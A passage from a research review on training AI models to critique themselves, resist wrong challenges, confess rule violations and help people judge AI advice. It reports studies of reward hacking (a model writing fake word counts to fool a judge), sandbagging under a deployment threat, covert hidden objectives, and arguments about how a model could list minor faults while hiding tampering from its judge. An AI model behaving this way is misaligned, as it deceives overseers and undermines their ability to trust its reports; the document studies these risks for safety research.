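Requiring the model to state a ruling reduced harmful flips even when the ruling was not rewarded. They fell from 10.3% of all questions in the untrained model to 2.9% with an unrewarded ruling and 1.0% with a rewarded one. When training rewarded only the accuracy of a single answer, right first answers rose from 67.6% to 71.4% over the run, but the share of them that the model abandoned under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

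### Better judgement or more stubbornness?

Fewer harmful flips could just mean that the model changes its answer less often, even when the challenger is right. Cases where exactly one side is right test for this. The table gives the rates over all 17 challengers.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
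| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

The trained models became much more likely to keep their answers when challenged, and they now reject nearly half of the right challenges to their wrong answers. The odds ratio shows whether they also became better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. For untrained Qwen, the odds of keeping a right answer despite a wrong challenge were 53.3 to 46.7, or 1.14. The odds of ending on a wrong answer despite a right challenge were 15.9 to 84.1, or 0.19. The ratio of the two is 6.0. It would be 1 for a model that ignored the content of challenges, because that model would resist right and wrong ones equally often.

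If training had only made Qwen more stubborn, both odds would have risen by about the same factor and the ratio would have stayed at 6.0. A model that kept 88.9% of its right answers in this way would accept only about 43% of right challenges. The trained model accepted 53.3%. Those ten points reflect better judgement, but most of the drop from 84.1% comes from the model giving way less readily.

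The trained model also gave different first answers, which could affect the comparison, so Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version the untrained model's first answers and the same objections. The trained Qwen's odds ratio was then about twice the untrained model's, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.7 times. They also biased the untrained models towards their first answers until the models switched as rarely as the trained ones. The biased models were still 4 to 12 points less accurate than the trained ones, depending on the model and the challenger. Instructions to hold firm had much less effect. The strongest wording raised the share of right answers that untrained Qwen kept only from 53% to 60%.

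Training this skill doesn't always improve judgement. Persuasion-balanced training, an earlier method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, teaches a model to resist persuasion towards wrong answers and accept it towards right ones. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the released Llama 3.1 8B model trained with this method on nine benchmarks. Compared with the original model, its rate of keeping right answers was 15 points higher, but its rate of accepting correct challenges was 15 points lower. Prompting is limited by the same trade-off between resistance and receptivity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the model's developers had trained it on different data, mostly short trivia questions.

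Whether the training helps depends on whether the model or the challenger is usually right. If they disagree 100 times and the model is right in 80, then at the rates in the table, untrained Qwen would settle about 60 disputes correctly and trained Qwen about 82. If the challenger is right in 80 instead, the untrained model would settle 78 correctly and the trained one only 60. The trained model does worse than the untrained one once the challenger is right in more than about 54% of disputes. On the 327 questions, Qwen was right in more than two thirds of such disputes.

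Training an AI system to withstand bad arguments can also make it withstand good ones. This matters for safety because the people who correct a system in important settings, such as doctors checking a diagnosis, may be right more often than the system is. The experiments used arguments from AI models about exam-style questions, so they don't show how a trained model would respond to a person with authority over it, or to an instruction to stop. Developers can adjust how readily a model accepts objections. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing a correct objection from 0.5 to 2, Qwen accepted 65% of correct objections instead of 58% in the test with shared first answers and objections, but kept 84% of its correct answers instead of 89%. The average of the two rates barely changed.

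All of the models were small. Four others, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved, but the largest gained only 2.3 points because it already rarely abandoned right answers. The training barely helped when both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. Qwen found the right answer in 4.3% of those cases, up from 3.5%, even though the training doubled the reward for doing so.

### Rewarding the critique itself

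Self-Disagreement rewards the ruling and the answers, while other methods reward the critique itself. Bao and colleagues score a critique by the corrections it leads to. Their model solves a maths problem, criticises its solution and then writes several corrections based on that critique. The critique's score is the share of corrections that are right, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect that it contains something invented. If six of eight corrections are right, the critique scores 0.75, or −0.25 if the rules detect an invention. When the original solution is already right, a sound critique scores highest by not prompting any changes to it.

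With this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on its first solutions and 76.6% after correcting them. It fixed wrong answers on 11.7% of all the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 6.4%. The researchers' version of SCoRe did so on 7.9% and 5.2%, so the new method fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Removing the reward for critiques cut the average score on four maths tests by about five points. The size of the overall gain is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 78.6% for its method on what seems to be the same test, while the rivals' scores are identical in both places.

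Scoring a critique by later success can still reward it for the wrong reason. As with RealCritic's scores, a critic can do well by solving the problem from scratch, and a useless comment gets full credit if the model would have solved the problem on a second try anyway. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts with images, rewards feedback only when it leads to a verifiable correction and treats other feedback as neutral. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific questions, basing the reward on how correctness changes between the first answer and the answer after criticism, not on the final answer alone.

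Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, trained models to critique themselves without using a reward. They first asked two models that already reason at length to critique their own solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model produced no informative critiques, and the 32-billion-parameter model produced them in 8.5% of cases. They then trained both on 1,730 examples. For many of these, a stronger model wrote the critique after being told whether the solution was right, and the researchers discarded any revision that was still wrong. At test time, the trained model keeps revising until its critique rates the answer correct or it reaches a limit.

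On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from the rounds of critique, since after training its first answers were right 57.3% of the time. For the larger model, training alone raised the accuracy of first answers from 72.1% to 77.7%, and critique added only about two more points. Supervised examples can work, at least when a stronger model writes them and they include approvals of right answers as well as corrections. But three rounds of critique nearly doubled the amount of text the smaller model wrote per problem, and some of its gain may come from the extra attempts.

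Mathematical proofs need a different signal, because a right final result doesn't make a proof valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded it according to how close its grade was to one given by mathematicians, so the critic could correctly grade a proof 0, cite a mistake that didn't exist and still earn the full reward.

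To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second checker on mathematicians' ratings of the critic's reports. It scores whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the grade, and the critic's reward is multiplied by that score. The reports' average score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Because the second checker gave those scores, the rise partly shows that the critic learned to satisfy it. The finished system, which used such critiques to revise its proofs, provides better evidence. Mathematicians gave its work on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

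### When nobody knows the answer

Almost all of these methods need an answer key to determine which answers to reward, which objections were right and which corrections succeeded. Essays, policy advice and moral questions have no answer key, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether their method could work in these areas.

Experts could supply the missing judgement, but they are expensive, so Shao and colleagues tried to rely on them less over time. For each new proof, the critic wrote several independent reports, and the second checker voted on whether the problems in them were real. If the checker confirmed enough reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If none of the reports contained a real problem, it received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to a person or dropped from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely,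 and the researchers found that its grades agreed well with experts'. It works partly because checking a stated problem in a proof is easier than finding one. An objection to policy advice may be as hard to check as the advice itself.

Another option is to compare a critique with one that a person wrote. *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates critics in this way. GPT-5.5 turns a person's feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the claims from the model's critique and pairs up the ones that match. The score is

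F1 = 2 × matches / (claims in the critique + points on the checklist).

If a critique raises five objections and three match a person's list of four, its F1 score is 6/9, or 0.67. Adding objections that aren't on the list lowers the score, which makes it a possible reward for training. But the score also penalizes sound objections that the person missed, so a critic trained on it would learn to find only the faults that people already notice.

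A model can also act as judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique creative writing and research reports, and first examined what a judge should evaluate. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised the judge's ratings of the critiques, but improved the revised texts little on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger model to carry out improved the revisions much more. A critique can look good but be useless to the model that has to apply it, and a strong writer can improve a text while ignoring the critique.

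Their judge therefore reads the request, the first text, the critique and the revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the result still fits the request. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained on these scores, helped the writer more than a critic with 120 billion parameters but without this training. When the researchers trained the critic and the writer in turn, the writer's score on one writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. But models supplied both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so the result doesn't rule out that the critic learned to steer the writer toward text that model judges tend to score highly.

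Constitutional AI ran into that problem in its second phase, where a written principle replaced the answer key. A model read two replies and chose the one that better fitted a principle, for example the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to give replies like the chosen ones. People who compared this assistant with ones trained on human feedback found it less harmful. But with too much training, it became overly harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, but they could do this only because they had read the replies and noticed the pattern.

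## Training a system to report its own faults

Methods such as SCoRe and Self-Disagreement use a critique to improve the answer. A model can also leave its answer unchanged and report what was wrong with it to an overseer, such as a developer or a monitoring program. This helps most when the answer looks fine but the model broke an instruction or took a shortcut to produce it. For example, a model can find a way around the tests so that its program passes all of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. A report succeeds if it is accurate, even if the answer stays wrong.

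### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports, which it calls confessions. Each one takes four steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual training process scores the answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
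2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. It then analyses whether the answer satisfied each of them, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether it covers the uncertainties.

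The score for the report never affects the score for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep whatever it earned by cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, it marked the description of the sport as satisfactory and the word counts as a failure, because the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

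Developers don't need to tell the reward model in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so they can add confessions to any training task, including essays and other work without an answer key. Barak and colleagues want to do this on a large scale. They chose not to show the reward model the chain of thought because doing so didn't help much, and because they want confessions to keep working if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

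### What the headline figure means

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets that differed from its training data and were designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, reward hacking and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developers didn't set). Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%.

As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% figure is the share of all runs that contained an unreported violation, not the share of violations that went unreported. In 1,000 runs, 44 would contain an unreported violation. That would be about 9% of the model's violations if it broke an instruction in 500 runs, but 44% if it did so in only 100. The second case is less likely because the tests deliberately provoked violations, but comparing confessions with other methods requires the share of violations that went unreported in each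 test.

The confessions can also report violations that didn't happen. OpenAI describes most errors of either kind as honest confusion. Gabriel Wu, a co-author of the study, wrote that false reports became slightly more common on some tests after the training. The reward model tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer text contains more sentences that a judge could read as an admission. McAleese and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with CriticGPT, whose longer critiques caught more bugs but also made more false claims.

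### Why honesty might earn more

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues expect it not to, because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a lie that survives checking. Let *h* be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and *f* the probability that it accepts a false one. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty earns more on average whenever

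*h* > *f*.

In one example, a model working on a programming task has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, so cheating earns more reward on average for the answer. But explaining how the cheat worked is easy even when the task is hard. If the judge would accept half of all false denials, admitting the cheat still earns more reward on average for the report, as long as the judge accepts more than half of true admissions.

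This argument assumes that admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer. If an admission reduced that reward by *c*, honesty would be the better strategy only when *h* − *c* > *f*. With *h* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.5, lying would be better if *c* were above 0.4. OpenAI's separate scores keep *c* at zero during training. That may be difficult to maintain, because developers who read a confession of cheating will want to stop the cheating, and penalising the model for what it confessed would raise *c* above zero.

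To report a fault, the model also has to detect it. A model that deliberately tricks a test can describe the trick, and Barak and colleagues expect the most blatant misbehaviour to be the easiest to confess. But a model that misreads its instructions detects no fault to report.

An honest confession must also be easy to check. This is plausible when the model names one fault, since the judge only has to look where the model points, but much less so when the model reports that nothing is wrong. In a forum discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the answer itself. So *f* is close to 1 for faults that the judge can't find alone, and an honest confession can hardly do better than that.

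Finally, the argument depends on the model being unsure what it can get away with. In the same discussion, one author accepted that a model able to predict the judge perfectly might learn to say whatever the judge would believe. The author argued that honesty is safer for real models because they will sometimes guess wrong, while a judge is very unlikely to reject an admission that comes with evidence.

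Other commenters linked this to an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it knows instead of what a person would conclude from looking at its work. The two reports are identical when the person is right, so training rewards both, but when the person is wrong it rewards only the report that matches the person's conclusion. One commenter noted that models cope well with random errors in their training signal but learn consistent ones, and these errors would be consistent.

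### Training against a judge that counts badly

OpenAI tested the argument by training on tasks like the chef's letter, with a weaker model judging both the answers and the confessions. The judge counted words badly, and the model learned to exploit this by labelling sentences with the required counts. At the start, the judge caught around half of the answers with wrong counts, according to Wu, and that share fell as training went on. Meanwhile, the share that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

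A model that confessed to a fault in every answer would also reach 100% on that measure. However, Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the counts were right, more so than the judge's verdicts on the answers. This is probably because to assess the letter, the judge had to count every sentence, but to check the confession, it only had to examine the sentence the model had named.

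The experiment lacked a control in which the model trained on the same tasks without any reward for confessing. Wu expects that its confessions would have been less accurate in that case, but the change in the cheating could explain part of the improvement. Many wrong counts early in training may have been plain mistakes, but a model that has learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of any length can easily describe what it is doing. Word counts are also unusually easy to check once somebody points to the right sentence, so the result is weak evidence that the training would work for faults such as a biased recommendation.

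### Confessions before and after training

To address questions about what the training had contributed, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of it. For each test, they gave a judge model a definition of the bad behaviour, and the judge sorted the confessions into five groups: those that named the behaviour as the reason an objective failed, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, didn't discuss it, or denied it.

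Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most confessions already denied the bad behaviour or didn't mention it. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version was much more likely to link the behaviour to an objective it had failed to meet, whereas the untrained version had often been unsure.

It is less clear that the model became more honest. Wu reports that the team examined a sample of the untrained model's errors and found no intentional omissions. At least some of the gain must therefore come from more thorough or more definite confessions. Wu does not rule out that honesty also improved, and argues that trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest for most purposes. More thorough reports help developers find faults whether or not the model became more honest.

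On one test the results seemed to get worse after training, with the model less likely to give a full confession. The test measures sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model is told that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues read these cases and found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They call these cases borderline. In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that this is a rare test where other experiments had already shown that the threat to deployment changed a model's answers, and that on most tests the same omission would have been mistaken for confusion. A co-author agreed that the result needed more study and wrote that the team was doing that work before deploying confessions.

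A test of honesty is better if it gives the model a reason to lie. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) does this by giving a model a hidden objective alongside the user's task and telling it to keep the objective strictly confidential. The objectives are chosen to be hard for an outside monitor to notice. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak gave agents a tool for reporting themselves and trained them to use it whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%. Across 15 environments unlike the training ones, the method beat monitors of similar ability that watched the agent from outside. Training on misbehaviour that the researchers had asked for also led agents to report misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. These results are stronger evidence than the 4.4% figure because the agents were acting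 covertly when they reported themselves.

### Faults that go unreported

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring because it suggests the model was rarely being deceptive, but it also means that confessions, like other forms of self-critique, miss errors that come from a misunderstanding.

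Models may also judge themselves too kindly. A model confesses in the turn after its answer, in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found that models overrated their own failing code in this position, among others. After seeing further results from that research, Wu concluded, with some surprise, that models go easier on themselves than on others in this format. Training may correct some of this, but Barak and colleagues had not yet compared a model's confessions about its own work with its reports on another model's.

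Another weakness is that the report has a fixed form. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer the report's questions honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought might reveal such a problem. They tested whether a monitor did better with the confession, the chain of thought or both, mostly on datasets that measure the influence of a hint or a bias. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. They think that tests on reward hacking would suit confessions better.

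Asking a model to check for errors makes a large difference, as a benchmark of flawed questions shows. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. One problem describes a library of 50 books, half of them English, 10% German and the rest Spanish, and then adds that 20% are German. A model that uses the first figure gets 20 Spanish books, and one that uses the second gets 15. The useful reply is to point out the contradiction. Each model received the flawed problems twice, once on their own and once with an instruction to check for errors.

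| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Some of the reasoning models noticed the inconsistency in their chain of thought but didn't mention it in the answer. Routinely asking models to report flaws should recover many of these cases. But even when explicitly instructed to do so, every model in the table missed more than a fifth of the flaws. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may report more flaws without being asked.

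### Harmless self-criticism

A system with a reason to mislead its overseers could admit some small, real faults and leave out a serious one. The report would be accurate but incomplete, and it would look more candid than a claim of perfection.

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues worked out when the reward would favour hiding a serious fault. Suppose the model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing this unaided. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge won't follow the explanation and will mark the report as inaccurate. An honest report then succeeds 95% of the time, while a report that lists only minor faults succeeds 99.9% of the time. The reward therefore favours silence about the tampering, even though the judge nearly always understands honest reports.

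A co-author replied that the team was trying to fix this by giving the judge more computing time than the model and by adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering. In the commenter's example, the first remedy would work only if it raised the judge's chance of noticing the tampering above 5%. If an accepted report earns 1 point and the judge still catches only one omission in a thousand, the second would work only if the penalty exceeded 49 points. The commenter proposed a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst true fault in the report, so that a list of trivial faults would earn less.

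Another suggestion was to plant opportunities for subtle cheating in the training tasks. Developers would know about these in advance, so they could reward a full account of the cheating even when it would otherwise be hard to detect. The weakness is that a capable model might recognise the planted cases and be honest only there. Any reward given only in training has a similar weakness if the model can tell when training is over. The author hopes that training can make honesty in confessions a reflex that the model can't switch off, much as developers could train it to put an exclamation mark after every "apple". But the author acknowledges that a model might then add misleading material to its own context before the confession, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

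These arguments concern what a system could have reason to do. Wu's team found no intentional omissions in the confessions they examined, so confusion is the more common problem in current models. A reviewer can't tell intentional omission from confusion by a report's tone, because a list of minor faults could come from an honest model that found nothing worse.

### What a model can know about its own reasons

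A model can write many useful confessions by rereading its answer, as any other model could. For example, it can count the words in a sentence without special access to itself. Explaining why it gave an answer is harder, because the cause may not appear in the text, and models often leave out the hint or cue that influenced them. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model may do this better than an outside monitor, because it can use its activations from writing the answer as well as the text.

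Training a model to report its own faults raises the question of whether it can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if the model registered the state internally before describing it and could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) credits the test behind that study to Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. Researchers record how a network's activations change when it processes a concept such as bread, add that change to the activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Because they made the change, they know what the right report is. Without any training for the task, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's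 *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its intelligible replies, depending on where in the network they made the change, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. In 30 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it, and then guess the concept.

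Even the detection is unreliable. With one strong setting, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of replies, though it reported injected thoughts more often. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of the input text. They think the models are detecting anomalies in general. In another kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well.

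Other evidence is more favourable. Lederman and Mahowald cite a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed and notes that people also have trouble explaining their own behaviour. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

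A state can also influence a model without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pattern of activations that represents pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the network at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But when they simply asked, the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

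This leaves some room for confession training, since a model can learn to report a state it would otherwise not mention. But the researchers could teach the correct report only because they had created the state themselves. When a model's answer has a natural cause, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, and a judge can check only whether the model's account sounds plausible. The sandbagging result is consistent with this, since the model could report that its answers were wrong more readily than it could explain why. In the forum discussion, one author suggested that a developer who wants to know whether the deployment threat caused the wrong answers should rerun the test without the threat.

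## How people use a system's arguments against itself

A developer can compare thousands of a system's confessions and change its training, but a user sees one answer with an objection attached and has to decide whether to follow the answer anyway. The user may follow a wrong answer despite the objection or reject a correct one because of it.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two failures misuse and disuse. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) found over-reliance among 108 people who answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong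 answer in 94 of 203 cases.

A warning can reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) while increasing under-reliance (rejecting right ones). Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and its users accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer means choosing the right one, so the users are right on 72 + 8 = 80 questions. A warning under every answer then makes them more sceptical, and they accept 75% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has halved, but the users are now right on only 60 + 14 = 74 questions.

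*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) focuses on whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Many of the 22 experiments it reviews tried to improve this ability, for example by adding explanations. These measures helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study, tested whether a model's critiques help people judge its work. The researchers trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, the text was a story about a king called Steve who does every job himself. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting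 is a video game.

Reviewers looked for as many flaws as they could find in summaries of long texts. They worked alone on some summaries, and on others they could adopt or edit up to eight critiques from the model. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. In summaries the model had written, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases with the critiques and 54% without them.

Some of the extra objections could have been unsound. The model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, and a reviewer who sees eight critiques may accept bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and to record the flaw. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared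 with 73% for reviewers working alone. Assisted reviewers raised more objections, so the number of invalid ones per summary still rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

The planted flaws are the firmest evidence, but they were in summaries written by people, so the result shows what a model can do as a critic of someone else's work. There was no list of known flaws for the model's own summaries. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the largest increase was in the minor faults they found. People mostly filtered the critiques, as they did with CriticGPT two years later, and edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

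### Flaws a model can recognise but not explain

The same models could also judge, yes or no, whether a summary contained a flaw. To test whether the models could explain every flaw they detected, Saunders and colleagues had each model choose between two of its answers in two ways. In the first, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the objections were, and the answer with the less serious objection won. If the yes-or-no rating picks better answers, the model detects some flaws that it doesn't explain convincingly to people.

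The ratings did better than the critiques on summaries and on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models, so larger models seemed unlikely to close it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because a model recognises the style of a writer who tends to produce weak summaries and rates the summary low without noticing any flaw in it.

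These models are several generations old, but the difference between a score and a written objection matters for any system that warns its users. A score alone can be accurate and still give readers nothing to check. Readers can check a written objection, but it may leave out the problem that lowered the score.

### Objections attached to advice

Unlike the reviewers in that experiment, whose job was to look for flaws, most people consult an AI system to get an answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested what happens when the assistant gives these people counter-explanations, which are short reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong. University graduates answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, made a final choice,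 learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

The researchers simulated the assistant so that they could control its accuracy, which was 71%, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. They measured reliance only when the person had first disagreed with the assistant. Over-reliance was the share of wrong recommendations that people switched to, and under-reliance was the share of right ones that they refused.

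Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations in the assistant's voice. For example, the assistant might diagnose bronchitis and add one or two reasons why the illness could be something else. One group never saw counter-explanations, another always saw them, and a third saw them only when their trust was 9 or 10. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

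At moments of high trust, people shown selective counter-explanations over-relied on the system 10% to 23% less than people shown none, depending on the task, and their final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. The sum of their rates of over-reliance and of rejecting correct recommendations was 19% to 36% lower. Since this is more than the fall in over-reliance, they must also have rejected fewer correct recommendations in at least some of the tasks. They seem to have weighed the reasons instead of just becoming more doubtful.

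Counter-explanations helped less when people always saw them. With the overconfident assistant, people did worse at moments of high trust when they saw constant counter-explanations than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine objections less closely when every answer has one. The comparison is imperfect because constant objections may also change who reaches high trust. In another experiment, a forced 10-second pause with no added text also reduced over-reliance at high trust, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down.

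A smaller test used a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. The model wrote ten chains of thought for each science question and recommended the most common answer. When users in one group had high trust, they also saw a chain of thought that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Their over-reliance at these moments was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in the other group. When their trust was low, they saw a chain of thought supporting the recommendation, and their under-reliance was 44.4%, compared with 65.1%. Unlike counterarguments that a model writes on request, those in this test could appear only when the model's samples disagreed.

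Outside an experiment, an assistant would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from earlier interactions, but their estimates were poor at finding moments of high or low trust. People also seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right. And an assistant that followed the full rule would show sceptical users only reasons to accept its answer, even when it could have given them good reasons to reject it. The researchers warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users about them. A system could instead show objections when there is reason to doubt the answer, regardless of the user's trust, but the experiments didn't test this.

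### Reading an argument for each answer

People who supervise an AI system often expect it to be right, so they may overlook signs that it isn't. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy based on Lord and colleagues' finding that people judge more fairly when they consider the opposite.

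Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, then questioned an older GPT model that they knew was usually but not always right. Asked directly, the model gave the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants read a model-written argument for each option before the conversation.

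Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. They raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, while the other participants raised them about fivefold. They were also right more often on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. This comes from an exploratory analysis, though, and the planned comparison found no significant benefit. Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read both arguments and 69% for the others. But the people who had read both gave less accurate probabilities overall, which Recchia and colleagues attribute partly to the other group's confidence in a model that was usually right.

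Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Working alone, they had been right 55% of the time. When the adviser knows much more than the reader, even a fair presentation of both sides gives the reader many chances to reject good advice. Researchers should therefore compare any warning with always accepting the advice, as well as with unaided judgement.

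### Giving people something to check

A system could also point to the claims in its answer that most need checking. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers work through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options.

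The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% of the time for people without them. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts had judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on its list was likely to steer a reader towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the items were. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. GPT-4's reasoning may have shaped what they looked for, and an error in that reasoning could easily reappear in its list of things to check.

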